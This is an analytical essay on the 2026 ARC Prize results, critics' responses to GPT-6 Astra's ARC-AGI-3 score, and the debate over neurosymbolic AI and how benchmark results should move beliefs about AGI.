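As in earlier years, the programs in the annual competition ran offline on Kaggle. ARC Prize required teams to publish their code before they received official private scores. The 2026 competition had separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and research papers.

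Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, compared with NVARC's winning 24.03% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from the hidden part of the test. Four teams passed 85%, the accuracy target for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. According to Faisal, no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

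Chen's score is slightly higher than the 90.4% that Claude Opus 5 reached in July on the semi-private puzzles, which people find about as hard as the private ones. The result also bears on the suspicion that commercial models do well because hidden tasks have leaked to their makers. ARC Prize never sends the private tasks to AI companies, yet Chen's offline program solved more than 90% of them. Practice on similar public puzzles may still be part of the explanation.

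The ARC-AGI-3 result answers a different objection, ARC Prize's argument in March that strategies built into a harness would not carry over to unseen games. Tufa Labs' system earned nearly three-quarters of the available score on games its developers had not seen, so whatever they built into it carried over quite well.

Simon Frieder, another entrant, described one highly ranked system in detail in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), which reports scores of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Both scores are from Kaggle's public leaderboards, which show standings during the contest, so the ARC-AGI-3 score does not mean that Frieder beat Tufa Labs in the final private ranking.

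Frieder used one open-source language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, inside the Codex agent software for both tests. For the puzzles, several agents separately wrote and tested programs to turn the input grids into the output grids. Another agent then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. Berman and Pang used similar refinement loops in 2025, but Frieder's language model ran offline on the competition's limited hardware.

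In the games, the agent makes a few moves at a time to test a hypothesis. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which it can still read when it can no longer see the earlier part of the game. These files work much like Astra's notes. Frieder did not retrain the model on the test games or give it a separately trained method of exploring.

Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the single graphics card allowed for the games. Its 176 billion parameters would take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, far more than the card can hold. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, stored the rest of them at three bits per parameter and retrained the model to limit the damage. Other changes made it generate text faster, which matters because there are only nine hours for all the games. Some entries also used weights that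 Frieder had improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success.

Frieder concludes that the scores come from many complementary choices in design, training and how the model is run, rather than from any single component. *Transforming Integer Grids* instead names perception, in its subtitle, as what governs success on ARC-AGI-3. The system it describes scored 16.53% on the hidden competition games. That doesn't refute the idea, but better perception evidently did not produce a high score by itself.

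Before pruning, Frieder's model had 44 times as many parameters as NVARC's winning model of 2025, and a company had to train it first, so its scores are weaker evidence that new methods can make up for smaller size. The methods were still essential, but they were applied to a much stronger language model.

Systems without such a model improved less. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a symbolic program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's 2025 system, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Faisal mentions a model of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% there. Both results are remarkable for their cost and size and would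 have beaten the 2025 winner's score, but they are more than 50 points below Chen's.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the foundation calls the "invention gap", tasks that require new ideas. In September, ARC Prize had said it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The games in ARC-AGI-3 test neither, because their rules are fixed and each has a definite goal.

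Invention will be harder to score than grids or games, which have definite outcomes, because somebody has to judge whether an idea is new and good. The human baseline could be a problem too. The first three tests were persuasive because members of the public could do what leading models could not. If ARC-AGI-4 asks for inventions that few people could produce in a 90-minute session, a low AI score will no longer show that AI lacks an ability ordinary people have.

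## What critics said when ARC-AGI-3 fell, September to December 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize reported the same day that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch, "Welcome to the AGI era," and much of what critics wrote that week was a reply to him.

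Brockman's claim was vaguer than the slogan. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and that people might one day look back on Astra as its start. Nobody can check yet how people will look back on it. OpenAI did not officially announce that it had built AGI.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in a way that people can check, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". EconoTimes pointed out in October that OpenAI had given no result for Astra on GDPval, a test built from paid work in 44 occupations. OpenAI did report that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC-AGI-3 involves no paid work, so even a perfect score would not show whether a system meets the charter's definition.

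Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, settled on the term "proto-AGI". He thought the evidence showed a major advance in rapid learning but not yet robust intelligence across all of ordinary life. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected further reactions from Australian specialists.

### Marcus's post of 3 September

Marcus published his reaction within hours of ARC Prize's results and called it "VERY tentative" in a footnote. He thought Astra looked impressive and, based on several reports, was a genuine advance.

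He then called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now built and used neurosymbolic world models in some of its most impressive work. He had campaigned for nearly a decade for such models, which represent how an environment works in explicit symbols. He based his claim on ARC Prize's description of the notes Astra kept during the games.

He called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and said nobody knew the answer. ARC Prize's figures give a small part of the answer. In the Standard harness, where Astra had to rely on its notes, its score fell from 62.7% at maximum effort to 17.5% at low effort. If Astra could dependably build a symbolic model of any new game, its score should not depend that much on one setting. But all these runs used games in one format, so they can't show whether the ability extends to anything else.

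Marcus also wrote, as ARC Prize did the same day, that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI. He suspected that Astra would have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and would do best in verifiable domains, where a computer or a clear rule can confirm that an answer is right. He gave no date or threshold, so the forecast is easier to support with examples than to refute.

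He complained that OpenAI had not explained how the system works, which made him less confident about what it could do and what new risks it brought. The complaint is reasonable, but it weakens his claim of vindication. If outsiders don't know what is inside Astra, they can't tell whether its engineers gave it symbolic components or whether it learned to write symbols by itself.

Critics also complained that enthusiasts had seen Astra early and skeptics had not. Ordinary users did have to wait. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, singled out the 99.9% as the most impressive result but had not yet tried the model. ARC Prize, however, had a full analysis ready on launch day, and both of its founders doubt that scaling alone leads to AGI, so at least some skeptics had seen the model early.

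Marcus ended with a challenge to Brockman. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had made a bet about ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them, and that he would like to see Astra try.

One task on the list that Marcus and Brundage published is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and then solve original puzzles in it. Astra's result is clearly relevant but doesn't complete the task, because the ARC games are tiny and wait for the player to move. Marcus didn't discuss the overlap. He also didn't cite any systematic attempt to test current models on the ten tasks, so "none so far" may partly mean that few people have tried.

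### What Astra wrote down

The notes behind Marcus's claim are short and technical. ARC Prize gives examples from two games. In one, s5i5, the player rotates a hub and changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms.

| Astra's note | What it records | Game |
|---|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | The level, how far the hub has turned, and the length of each mechanism | s5i5 |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to click for each operation | s5i5 |
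| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and which way the player faces | wa30 |

Here 9 and 14 are colours. To lengthen the colour-14 mechanism, Astra can look up "14+" and click the cell at (59,11). The notes and plans like the one quoted earlier together contain the current state, the available operations and an ordered list of steps. Researchers in symbolic AI have written planning programs with these three parts since the 1970s, so Marcus had good reason to recognise them.

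ARC Prize calls the notation an algebraic shorthand that falls short of a full programming language. Astra has to read its own notes and carry them out, because no separate program executes them. It can misread them, as Berman found with rules written in English.

### Built-in symbols or learned ones

Before Astra appeared, Marcus had argued in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) that language models will not reach AGI unless developers add symbolic techniques to them. Astra's notes partly fit this claim, because a game like s5i5 has an exact state and exact operations, and a player who writes them down precisely can plan several moves ahead without losing track.

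The programs that Astra wrote in the PRO-LONG harness are better evidence for Marcus. For harder games, they grew into small software libraries. The arrangement was neurosymbolic because the model supplied the ideas and a conventional symbolic system did the calculating, running the code exactly as written.

The results give much less support to the other half of Marcus's claim, that developers have to add the symbols. OpenAI has not said that anyone designed Astra's notation, and the model seems to have invented it during play. If so, training a network produced what he thought engineers would have to supply.

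That outcome is consistent with Richard Sutton's Bitter Lesson, which favours learning over human design. Before Astra's release, Scientific American quoted Sutton as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The same article reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Sutton objects to symbols that people craft by hand, so his objection doesn't apply to a network that learns to write its own. LeCun's remark is harder to reconcile with Astra if he meant symbols of every kind.

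Research on the internals of neural networks also suggests that training can produce symbolic structure. Smolensky (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that networks behaved largely the same after the process that forms their internal representations was replaced with an equation describing a structure of symbols. This worked for small networks that manipulate lists and for large language models doing arithmetic, logic, programming and language tasks. Altering the symbolic structure also changed a language model's behaviour in the intended way, so the model was evidently using it.

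Smolensky presents the finding as reconciling the two traditions. It supports the old idea that intelligent behaviour depends on structured combinations of symbols, which Marcus can fairly welcome. It also implies that ordinary neural networks can acquire those structures without anyone building them in. The work did not cover Astra or the ARC games, but it makes it more plausible that Astra's notes came from learning.

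It is also uncertain how much the shorthand contributed to Astra's scores. ARC Prize did not report how Astra scores when it has to keep notes of the same length in plain English, a comparison that would show whether the symbols matter or only the memory. The visible notes mattered most in the Standard harness. In the adapter, Astra could also draw on its hidden reasoning, which outsiders cannot read to check whether it is symbolic.

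The word "neurosymbolic" is also as loose here as it was in the debate over refinement loops. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe the field as a "broad church", and Case and Danger call the term a wide umbrella. People can use a term this broad to credit hand-built logic engines for a language model's private shorthand, even though those engines played no part in it.

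### AlexNot, a solver with no neural network

Case and Danger directly tested how much hand-built symbols can do. Their program, AlexNot, looks for the short program that best compresses a puzzle's demonstrations, on the principle that a rule describing the examples briefly has probably captured the idea behind them. It improves a population of candidate programs by evolutionary search. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the core knowledge Chollet listed for ARC, guide the search. People can read every step of the reasoning.

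AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or 13.33%, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, cost 20 cents per task, more than 5,000 times as much. GPT-4.5 had scored zero on the semi-private tasks in March 2025, so 13.33% is a real achievement for a program with no training data. Case and Danger compare it with the top three private scores of 2025, the third of which was 12.64%. The comparison slightly favors AlexNot, because its developers could study the public tasks while writing their pattern-matchers.

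AlexNot and NVARC's neural system together scored 31.53%, 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score of 24.03%. If AlexNot also solved about 13% of the hidden tasks, more than half of its solutions were to puzzles NVARC missed. This estimate is rough because NVARC's score came from the final private ranking and the combined score from the leaderboard. Still, a gain of that size suggests the two methods fail on different puzzles, as advocates of hybrid systems have long argued.

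Case and Danger present AlexNot as a demonstration that symbolic reasoning can be cheap and readable and can work with little data. A second version recovers known differential equations from small amounts of noisy data, so the method works on more than coloured grids. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they also sketch ways for language models to become hybrids by writing their own symbolic tools, much as Astra did in PRO-LONG.

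Symbolic code written by a language model has been far more accurate than symbolic code written by people. Simon Frieder's competition entry, whose agents wrote their own programs, reached 87.22% on the same leaderboard. The two systems differ enormously in size and computing budget, so the gap in their scores can't be attributed solely to who or what wrote the code. It does show that most of the progress in 2026 came from having trained networks write the programs, which were still useful for solving the puzzles.

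### How ARC Prize read its own result

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do and described the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation. It had designed ARC-AGI-3 to test whether an AI system could efficiently build a model of an unfamiliar world and reach goals in it without instructions, and it wrote that Astra "clears this bar". Chollet and Knoop reviewed the analysis before publication, which suggests that they did not object strongly to its conclusions, but their review is not a signed statement from either of them.

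ARC Prize also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It had already taken this position when it launched the test in March. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small set of skills, with fixed rules and definite goals, while real life is more complicated and open-ended.

ARC Prize was wrong to expect action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Astra needed only about half as many moves as the human baseline. ARC Prize now thinks that only brute-force methods still use wasteful numbers of moves to win.

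The number of moves matters more to the critics' case than the headline score, because Chollet defined intelligence as acquiring skill efficiently, and counting moves is the closest the ARC series comes to measuring experience. By that measure, Astra learned most levels from less experience than the typical person who finished them.

A critic can reply that the count starts at the game's first move and leaves out everything Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition also takes into account. ARC Prize cannot measure how much a commercial model has practiced on games and puzzles. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the test, so it would be hard to agree on a fair way to count prior experience.

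Astra still costs far more to run than a human brain. ARC Prize estimated that a brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, roughly half a million times as much. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI's price also has to cover hardware, staff and profit, while the human figure leaves out food, wages and education. Even after a large correction, the brain would still use far less energy.

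### What critics said next

Mitchell and LeCun appear to have made no public comment on Astra's ARC score by early December. A week after the launch, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, restated the case against scaling in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Newport (2026) was answering Anthropic employees who had warned that superintelligent AI might kill billions of people. He wrote that "simply scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough" and argued that many key technical innovations were still missing. Superintelligence is a much higher bar than ARC-AGI-3, so Astra's result does not refute him. But he did not say which innovations were missing, which makes it hard to know what result would refute him.

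Marcus soon turned to other subjects. By 10 September he was discussing a warning about the risks of AI from an industry insider named Coxon. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but called the account "disconcerting (and plausible)" (Talking Points Memo, *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*). In a PBS News interview on 29 September, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he argued that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. On 13 October, in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) questioned the companies' valuations and described so-called rogue AI as "really just bad software".

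None of these arguments depends on whether language models can reach AGI. A system can be dangerous or unprofitable whether or not it can reason, and Marcus worried about reliability long before ARC-AGI-3 existed.

Marcus returned to the question of general ability in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" and gave three reasons for not treating it as a sign of AGI.

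One reason was that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have found the proof alone. The title of Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) credits Claude and Alpöge jointly and names Claude first. The system's need for an expert guide is a good reason to deny that it was a fully autonomous mathematician, but it does not show that the guide did most of the mathematics.

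Marcus also stressed the role of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and of its library, more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over several years. Lean is a clearer case of built-in symbolic machinery than Astra's notes, because people designed it and it applies its rules the same way every time. But Lean mainly checks whether a proof is valid, and somebody or something still has to find the proof. The result supports the view that a trained network achieves more with a reliable symbolic checker, which is a narrower claim than that the network needs symbolic parts of its own.

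Finally, he doubted that the method would carry over to fields such as biology, business or robotics, where answers are hard to verify. He compared the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he regarded as brute force that led to little else. The comparison fits Lean's library, which is useful only for mathematics, but it fits Claude less well, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while companies use Claude for programming and many other kinds of work.

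Marcus added that a proof of 250,000 pages was hardly elegant. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted the next day that this figure had been a joke and put the true length at about 60,000 pages. Marcus's point about elegance still holds at that length.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, drew the opposite lesson from the same proof. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of making better AI. He and Marcus agree that AI advances fastest where results can be checked, but Marcus has in mind mathematics and a few similar fields, while Yudkowsky includes AI research, which could then speed up progress everywhere else. ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle this disagreement,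 because its software can always check whether a player has finished a level.

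## Were failure and success given the same weight?

Most of the critics said early on that passing an ARC test would not prove a machine had general intelligence. Several also treated failing one as proof that a machine lacked it. Both claims can be true, but anyone who lowers their estimate of AI after a failure has to raise it after a success, by an amount that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

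### How far a result should move belief

A result is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if the result is more likely when the first is true. If systems near general ability fail a test as often as systems far from it, we can't tell from a failure which kind we are looking at.

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that the leading AI systems are near general ability, and expects near systems to fail a certain test 30% of the time and far ones 90% of the time. Out of 100 imagined systems, 30 would be near and 70 far.

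| | Near general ability | Far from it | Share that are near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Fail the test | 9 | 63 | 12.5% |
| Pass the test | 21 | 7 | 75% |

After a failure the critic's belief should fall from 30% to 12.5%, and after a pass it should rise to 75%. A pass changes the belief more because the critic expected only 28 of the 100 systems to pass. Failures change it less but happen more often. The two effects cancel out, so nobody can reasonably expect a test to make them more skeptical on average.

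A critic can accept all this and still say "not AGI" after a model passes. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance the model is AGI, and expects the same failure rates, ends up at 27%, which is a large change but still well short of conviction. Refusing to call GPT-6 Astra AGI in September 2026 was therefore not in itself a sign of bias. A critic would be biased if they lowered their estimate after every bad score but didn't raise it after good ones.

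### When a pass can count for less

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that science advances by trying to refute theories, since no number of successes can prove one. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge applied this to ARC, arguing that the tests can refute the claim that a model has human-level intelligence but can't prove it, so even a score of 100% would be "irrelevant".

The first half of that is sound. Suppose near systems always pass, and far ones pass 80% of the time.

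| | Near general ability | Far from it | Share that are near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| Pass the test | 30 | 56 | 35% |

A single failure is now conclusive, while a pass raises the original 30% by only about five percentage points. That increase is small, but it still counts. A pass would be irrelevant only if far systems passed exactly as often as near ones, in which case a failure would be irrelevant too.

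Anyone who uses these lopsided numbers must also expect 86 systems in 100 to pass. A critic who expected the test to remain unsolved for years believed that far systems rarely pass it, which is the assumption behind the first table. That critic can't switch to the second table once a system has passed.

For ARC-AGI-2, at least, it was realistic to expect many systems far from AGI to pass. By ARC Prize's own standard, a system that cannot play the ARC-AGI-3 games is not AGI, yet some such systems match people on the older puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Seven of the models listed since July 2026 scored above 60% on the first test and below 10% on the second. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, and a better memory would have helped some of these models, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the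 seven. Even so, critics who warned in 2025 that a pass on ARC-AGI-2 would show little were largely right.

Nobody can make the same check for ARC-AGI-3 until a harder test of the same kind exists. For now, people can only guess how often a system far from general intelligence would pass ARC-AGI-3.

### What the critics said at each stage

| Critic | Said in advance | After low scores | After high scores | Do the statements fit? |
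|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Doubted in 2024 that a language model would soon beat ARC-AGI-1; in February 2026 gave ARC-AGI-3 about a year | Current AI struggles with ARC-AGI-2, and bigger models won't be enough | Called for new intuitions after o3; moved his AGI forecast forward after Astra | Yes |
| ARC Prize | A pass would not prove AGI | "We do not yet have AGI" | Meaningful progress, but no claim of AGI | Yes on AGI; unresolved on whether new ideas were needed |
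| Mitchell | A correct grid may not show abstraction | Apparently nothing on either set of launch scores | Apparently nothing on Astra | Yes, as far as they go |
| Bouchard | A pass would not show AGI | Slow progress on such tests is evidence against AGI soon | Progress is better tracked in other ways | Yes on AGI; no on progress |
| Marcus | A pass may be necessary for AGI but is not sufficient | Apparently nothing on either set of launch scores | Not proof of AGI, but "extraordinarily vindicating" for symbolic models | Yes on AGI; doubtful on vindication |

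All five had stated their caveat before the relevant scores rose. Having done so, they could no longer fairly claim that the other side should be greatly surprised if the test remained unbeaten. None of them changed their standard on the narrow question of whether a pass proves AGI.

François Chollet's predictions held up best, because he expected both the near-zero start and the quick rise. In a February 2026 post, written before the games were released and later quoted in a Hacker News discussion of Astra, he said he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year". He wrote that they did very badly with a minimal harness, but that their scores would climb fast if the big labs targeted the test as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2.

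After Astra, according to the same discussion, Chollet wrote that the progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also moved his forecast for AGI closer. The lopsided numbers are justified in his case because he expected the test to be beaten, so the result itself should have changed his views little. He had misjudged the speed of progress, and he changed his mind about that.

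A commenter in the thread asked whether six months is so different from a year, since true surprises usually involve a factor of ten. That's fair, because a factor of two on one forecast is a small miss, and it would be odd to rethink everything over it. But Chollet had also left himself an excuse with his remark about labs targeting the test, and he doesn't appear to have used it.

ARC Prize was blunter than Chollet when scores were low. When it previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, it wrote of the gap between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder). When it released its human results in April 2026, it repeated that AGI had not arrived and added, "This dataset is the receipt."

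Those statements treat passing as a requirement for AGI, and they are compatible with declining to call Astra AGI. But since September nobody has been able to use ARC-AGI-3, at least with the Provider Adapter, to show that the best AI lacks something ordinary people have. Mike Knoop's reaction, quoted in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, was that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Knoop was right to cite a lack of evidence for AGI rather than the evidence against it that the foundation had in April.

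The foundation has not said whether its earlier claims about new ideas still hold. Knoop thought in December 2025 that the games would require new ideas, and the technical paper of March 2026 described reasoning models as bound to task-specific training. ARC Prize revisits neither claim in its analysis of Astra. Whether Knoop was right depends on whether Astra rests on a new idea or OpenAI mostly did more of what it was already doing. OpenAI says in its launch post only that the model combines years of research and "big bets" in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which fits either possibility. In an endorsement in the same post, Greg Kamradt calls Astra the best model the foundation has ever tested. He wrote in 2025 that scaling up would not close gaps like this one, but he does not explain in the endorsement what did.

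Melanie Mitchell said so little about the headline scores, in either direction, that she is hard to fault or to test. She did show simple errors that o1-pro and other models had made on ARC puzzles, in a talk that Yarrow Bouchard recommended in January 2026. Her main contribution was to measure how often a correct grid comes with the intended rule. That rate is only assumed in the tables above, and nobody has the figure for Astra.

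Bouchard's record is the most mixed. The May 2025 post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argued that "slow (or non-existent) progress" on problems that people find easy was strong enough evidence against AGI arriving very soon, and gave ARC-AGI-2 as the first example. By the same reasoning, fast progress should weaken the argument. The top score rose from 3% to 54% in eight months, so Bouchard should have moved at least some way towards the other side. Instead, Bouchard called the results a science project and looked for better measures.

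In Bouchard's defense, Andrej Karpathy's warnings about labs training on benchmark-like material came out in November and December 2025, so Bouchard had learned something new about how a score can rise. He was also right to suspect, in the May post, that the deadline for at least one prominent prediction of AGI would pass before anyone solved ARC-AGI-2, as Elon Musk's did. Still, if training on similar puzzles makes the leaderboard a poor guide to progress, it was never the best available measure, and its low scores deserved less attention too.

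Gary Marcus didn't use either set of near-zero launch scores, so he can't be accused of exploiting those failures. The problem is that he used both failure and success to support his other thesis, that AI needs symbolic components. Before Astra, his *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* gave language models' persistent weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation as a key reason for combining networks with classical AI. After Astra, he counted a model's success as vindication of the same idea.

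Failure and success can't both support the same thesis merely by occurring. Marcus can count both as support if Astra succeeded *because* of its symbolic notes, and the notes give him some basis for arguing that. But then some other outcome must count against him, such as a model mastering the games without keeping anything that looks like a symbolic record, and he has not named such an outcome. Richard Sutton, who expects learning to beat hand-built symbols, would also have predicted that a trained network would eventually score highly, so the high score alone doesn't favour Marcus over Sutton.

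Marcus also predicted in the same post that the early enthusiasm about Astra would be "tempered over time". That hasn't happened on ARC-AGI-3, because later models have confirmed that the test can be beaten. On broader measures, it happened within about two days. Pixel Magazine reported on 5 September that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the research group Epoch AI put Astra clearly first on its own index, ahead of 267 other models.

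### Todd's complaint about lists of failures

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, complains more broadly that Marcus lists things AI can't do, newer models learn to do them, and Marcus then keeps making new lists.

This is partly unfair. Any list of what current models get wrong will go out of date if AI improves at all, and Marcus has never denied that it has improved. He could also say that the listed mistakes were only symptoms. The weaknesses he calls persistent in *Even more good news* are general ones, and a model can stop making last year's planning mistakes while making new ones.

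But this defence weakens Marcus's argument more than it helps. If the items were only symptoms that come and go, a list of them was never strong evidence that language models had reached a limit. If each failure did count against the models when Marcus published it, each repair has to count in their favour. "Persistent weakness in generalisation" is also hard to refute without a stated threshold, because one can always find another example.

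Marcus's best answer to Todd is therefore his bet with Miles Brundage. Marcus agreed to a fixed list of ten tasks and a 2027 deadline, so he can't swap in new tasks when AI learns the old ones. He loses if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the deadline. If AI still can't do most of them by then, Todd's complaint will look much weaker.

### Tests picked because models fail them

ARC has the same problem as a list of failures, because its designers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't. Kamradt's announcement of ARC-AGI-2, as Willison quotes it, called this "the opposite design choice" from other benchmarks, which test superhuman skill or specialist knowledge. A forum user told Bouchard in 2025 that the puzzles looked adversarially selected and so were a poor reason to change one's timelines. Bouchard replied that most popular benchmarks just reward memorised text,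 and wanted more tests that people nearly always pass and AI almost always fails.

Such tests are worth building because they find real gaps and give researchers something to aim at. But their scores will start near zero whether AI is close to general ability or far from it. If the chance of a low launch score is 100% in both columns of the first table, the belief stays at 30%.

At launch, the designers learn that suitable tasks still exist. In March 2026 that was good evidence that AGI had not been reached, since a true AGI would have left no such tasks to find. It was poor evidence of how far off AGI was, because the launch score can be the same whether one gap remains or a thousand.

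How long a test remains unsolved is more informative, because the two sides expected different results. Suppose a critic gives a 30% chance that current methods can close this kind of gap. If they can, the critic expects a new test to be solved within a year 80% of the time, and if they can't, only 20% of the time. The critic should then lower the 30% to about 10% if the test remains unsolved after a year, or raise it to 63% if the test is solved. The rates are invented, but anyone who thinks the current approach is blocked must believe something similar.

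The next table uses a threshold of 80% on the semi-private tasks and counts only commercial models without an outside developer's loop. ARC-AGI-3 has two rows, one for each official setup.

| Test | Released | First score above 80% | System | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | About 11 months |
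| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 25 March 2026 | 99.9%, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Just over 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 25 March 2026 | 81.2%, by early December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 8 months |

The Provider Adapter probably matches the first two tests more closely. Those puzzles arrive in a single request, so a model's reasoning stays in its context until it answers. Memory became an issue only with the games, which involve many separate requests.

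The threshold makes some difference. At 85%, the prize's accuracy target, Deep Think misses by less than one puzzle, and Fable 5.2 falls short in the Standard harness. At 60%, Astra would have passed in both setups on the same day.

The first figure in the last column exaggerates the apparent acceleration from five years to eleven months to five months.

Few labs gave ARC-AGI-1 much attention for most of those five years. The test lasted six months if counted from the prize's launch in June 2024, though the best score was already about 34% at the launch. Measured this way, the three tests lasted six, eleven and five to eight months, so the trend disappears.

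AI systems beat both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 within a year, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the approach was blocked. A critic can still reply that the missing ideas arrived quickly, but nobody can check that without knowing what OpenAI or Google changed.

The date of the first high score also doesn't show how few companies have achieved one. On ARC Prize's list, so far only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have models above 90% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In September and October, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10%, a DeepSeek model 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%. Those three models scored between 57% and 79% on the older puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where success has spread across the industry. The three leading labs may have done better on the games because they have more money or because they tried harder.

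### The same rule for enthusiasts

The rule applies equally to people who explain away low scores and celebrate high ones. OpenAI is the clearest example, though it behaved better than that description suggests.

In July 2026 OpenAI blamed ARC Prize's harness for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion. It noted that such tests measure settings and prompts as well as the model, and advised anyone comparing models to use results with retained reasoning and compaction. The complaint was reasonable, and ARC Prize's September tests confirmed it.

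In its launch post five weeks later, OpenAI set Astra's 99.9%, obtained with those two settings, beside Sol's 7.8%, obtained without them. In a footnote, it explains which harness Astra used and says the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't mention that Sol's score came from the harness it had criticised. OpenAI used 7.8% as Sol's score in September even though it had considered that figure a misleading measure of Sol in July.

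Astra would still have been well ahead in a fair comparison. intenex quotes a note on the scorecard estimating that Sol would reach roughly 30% with the newer harness, which would make the rise about 70 points instead of 92. The mismatch is more puzzling because OpenAI had little to gain from it.

TNW also reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, its result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% came from the high setting. OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort level. *Fortune* found that five other figures in the post changed after publication. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that late changes are routine and suggested that companies should say what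 they changed. The choice of setting hardly matters on ARC-AGI-3, because Astra scored above 96% at every effort level in the adapter.

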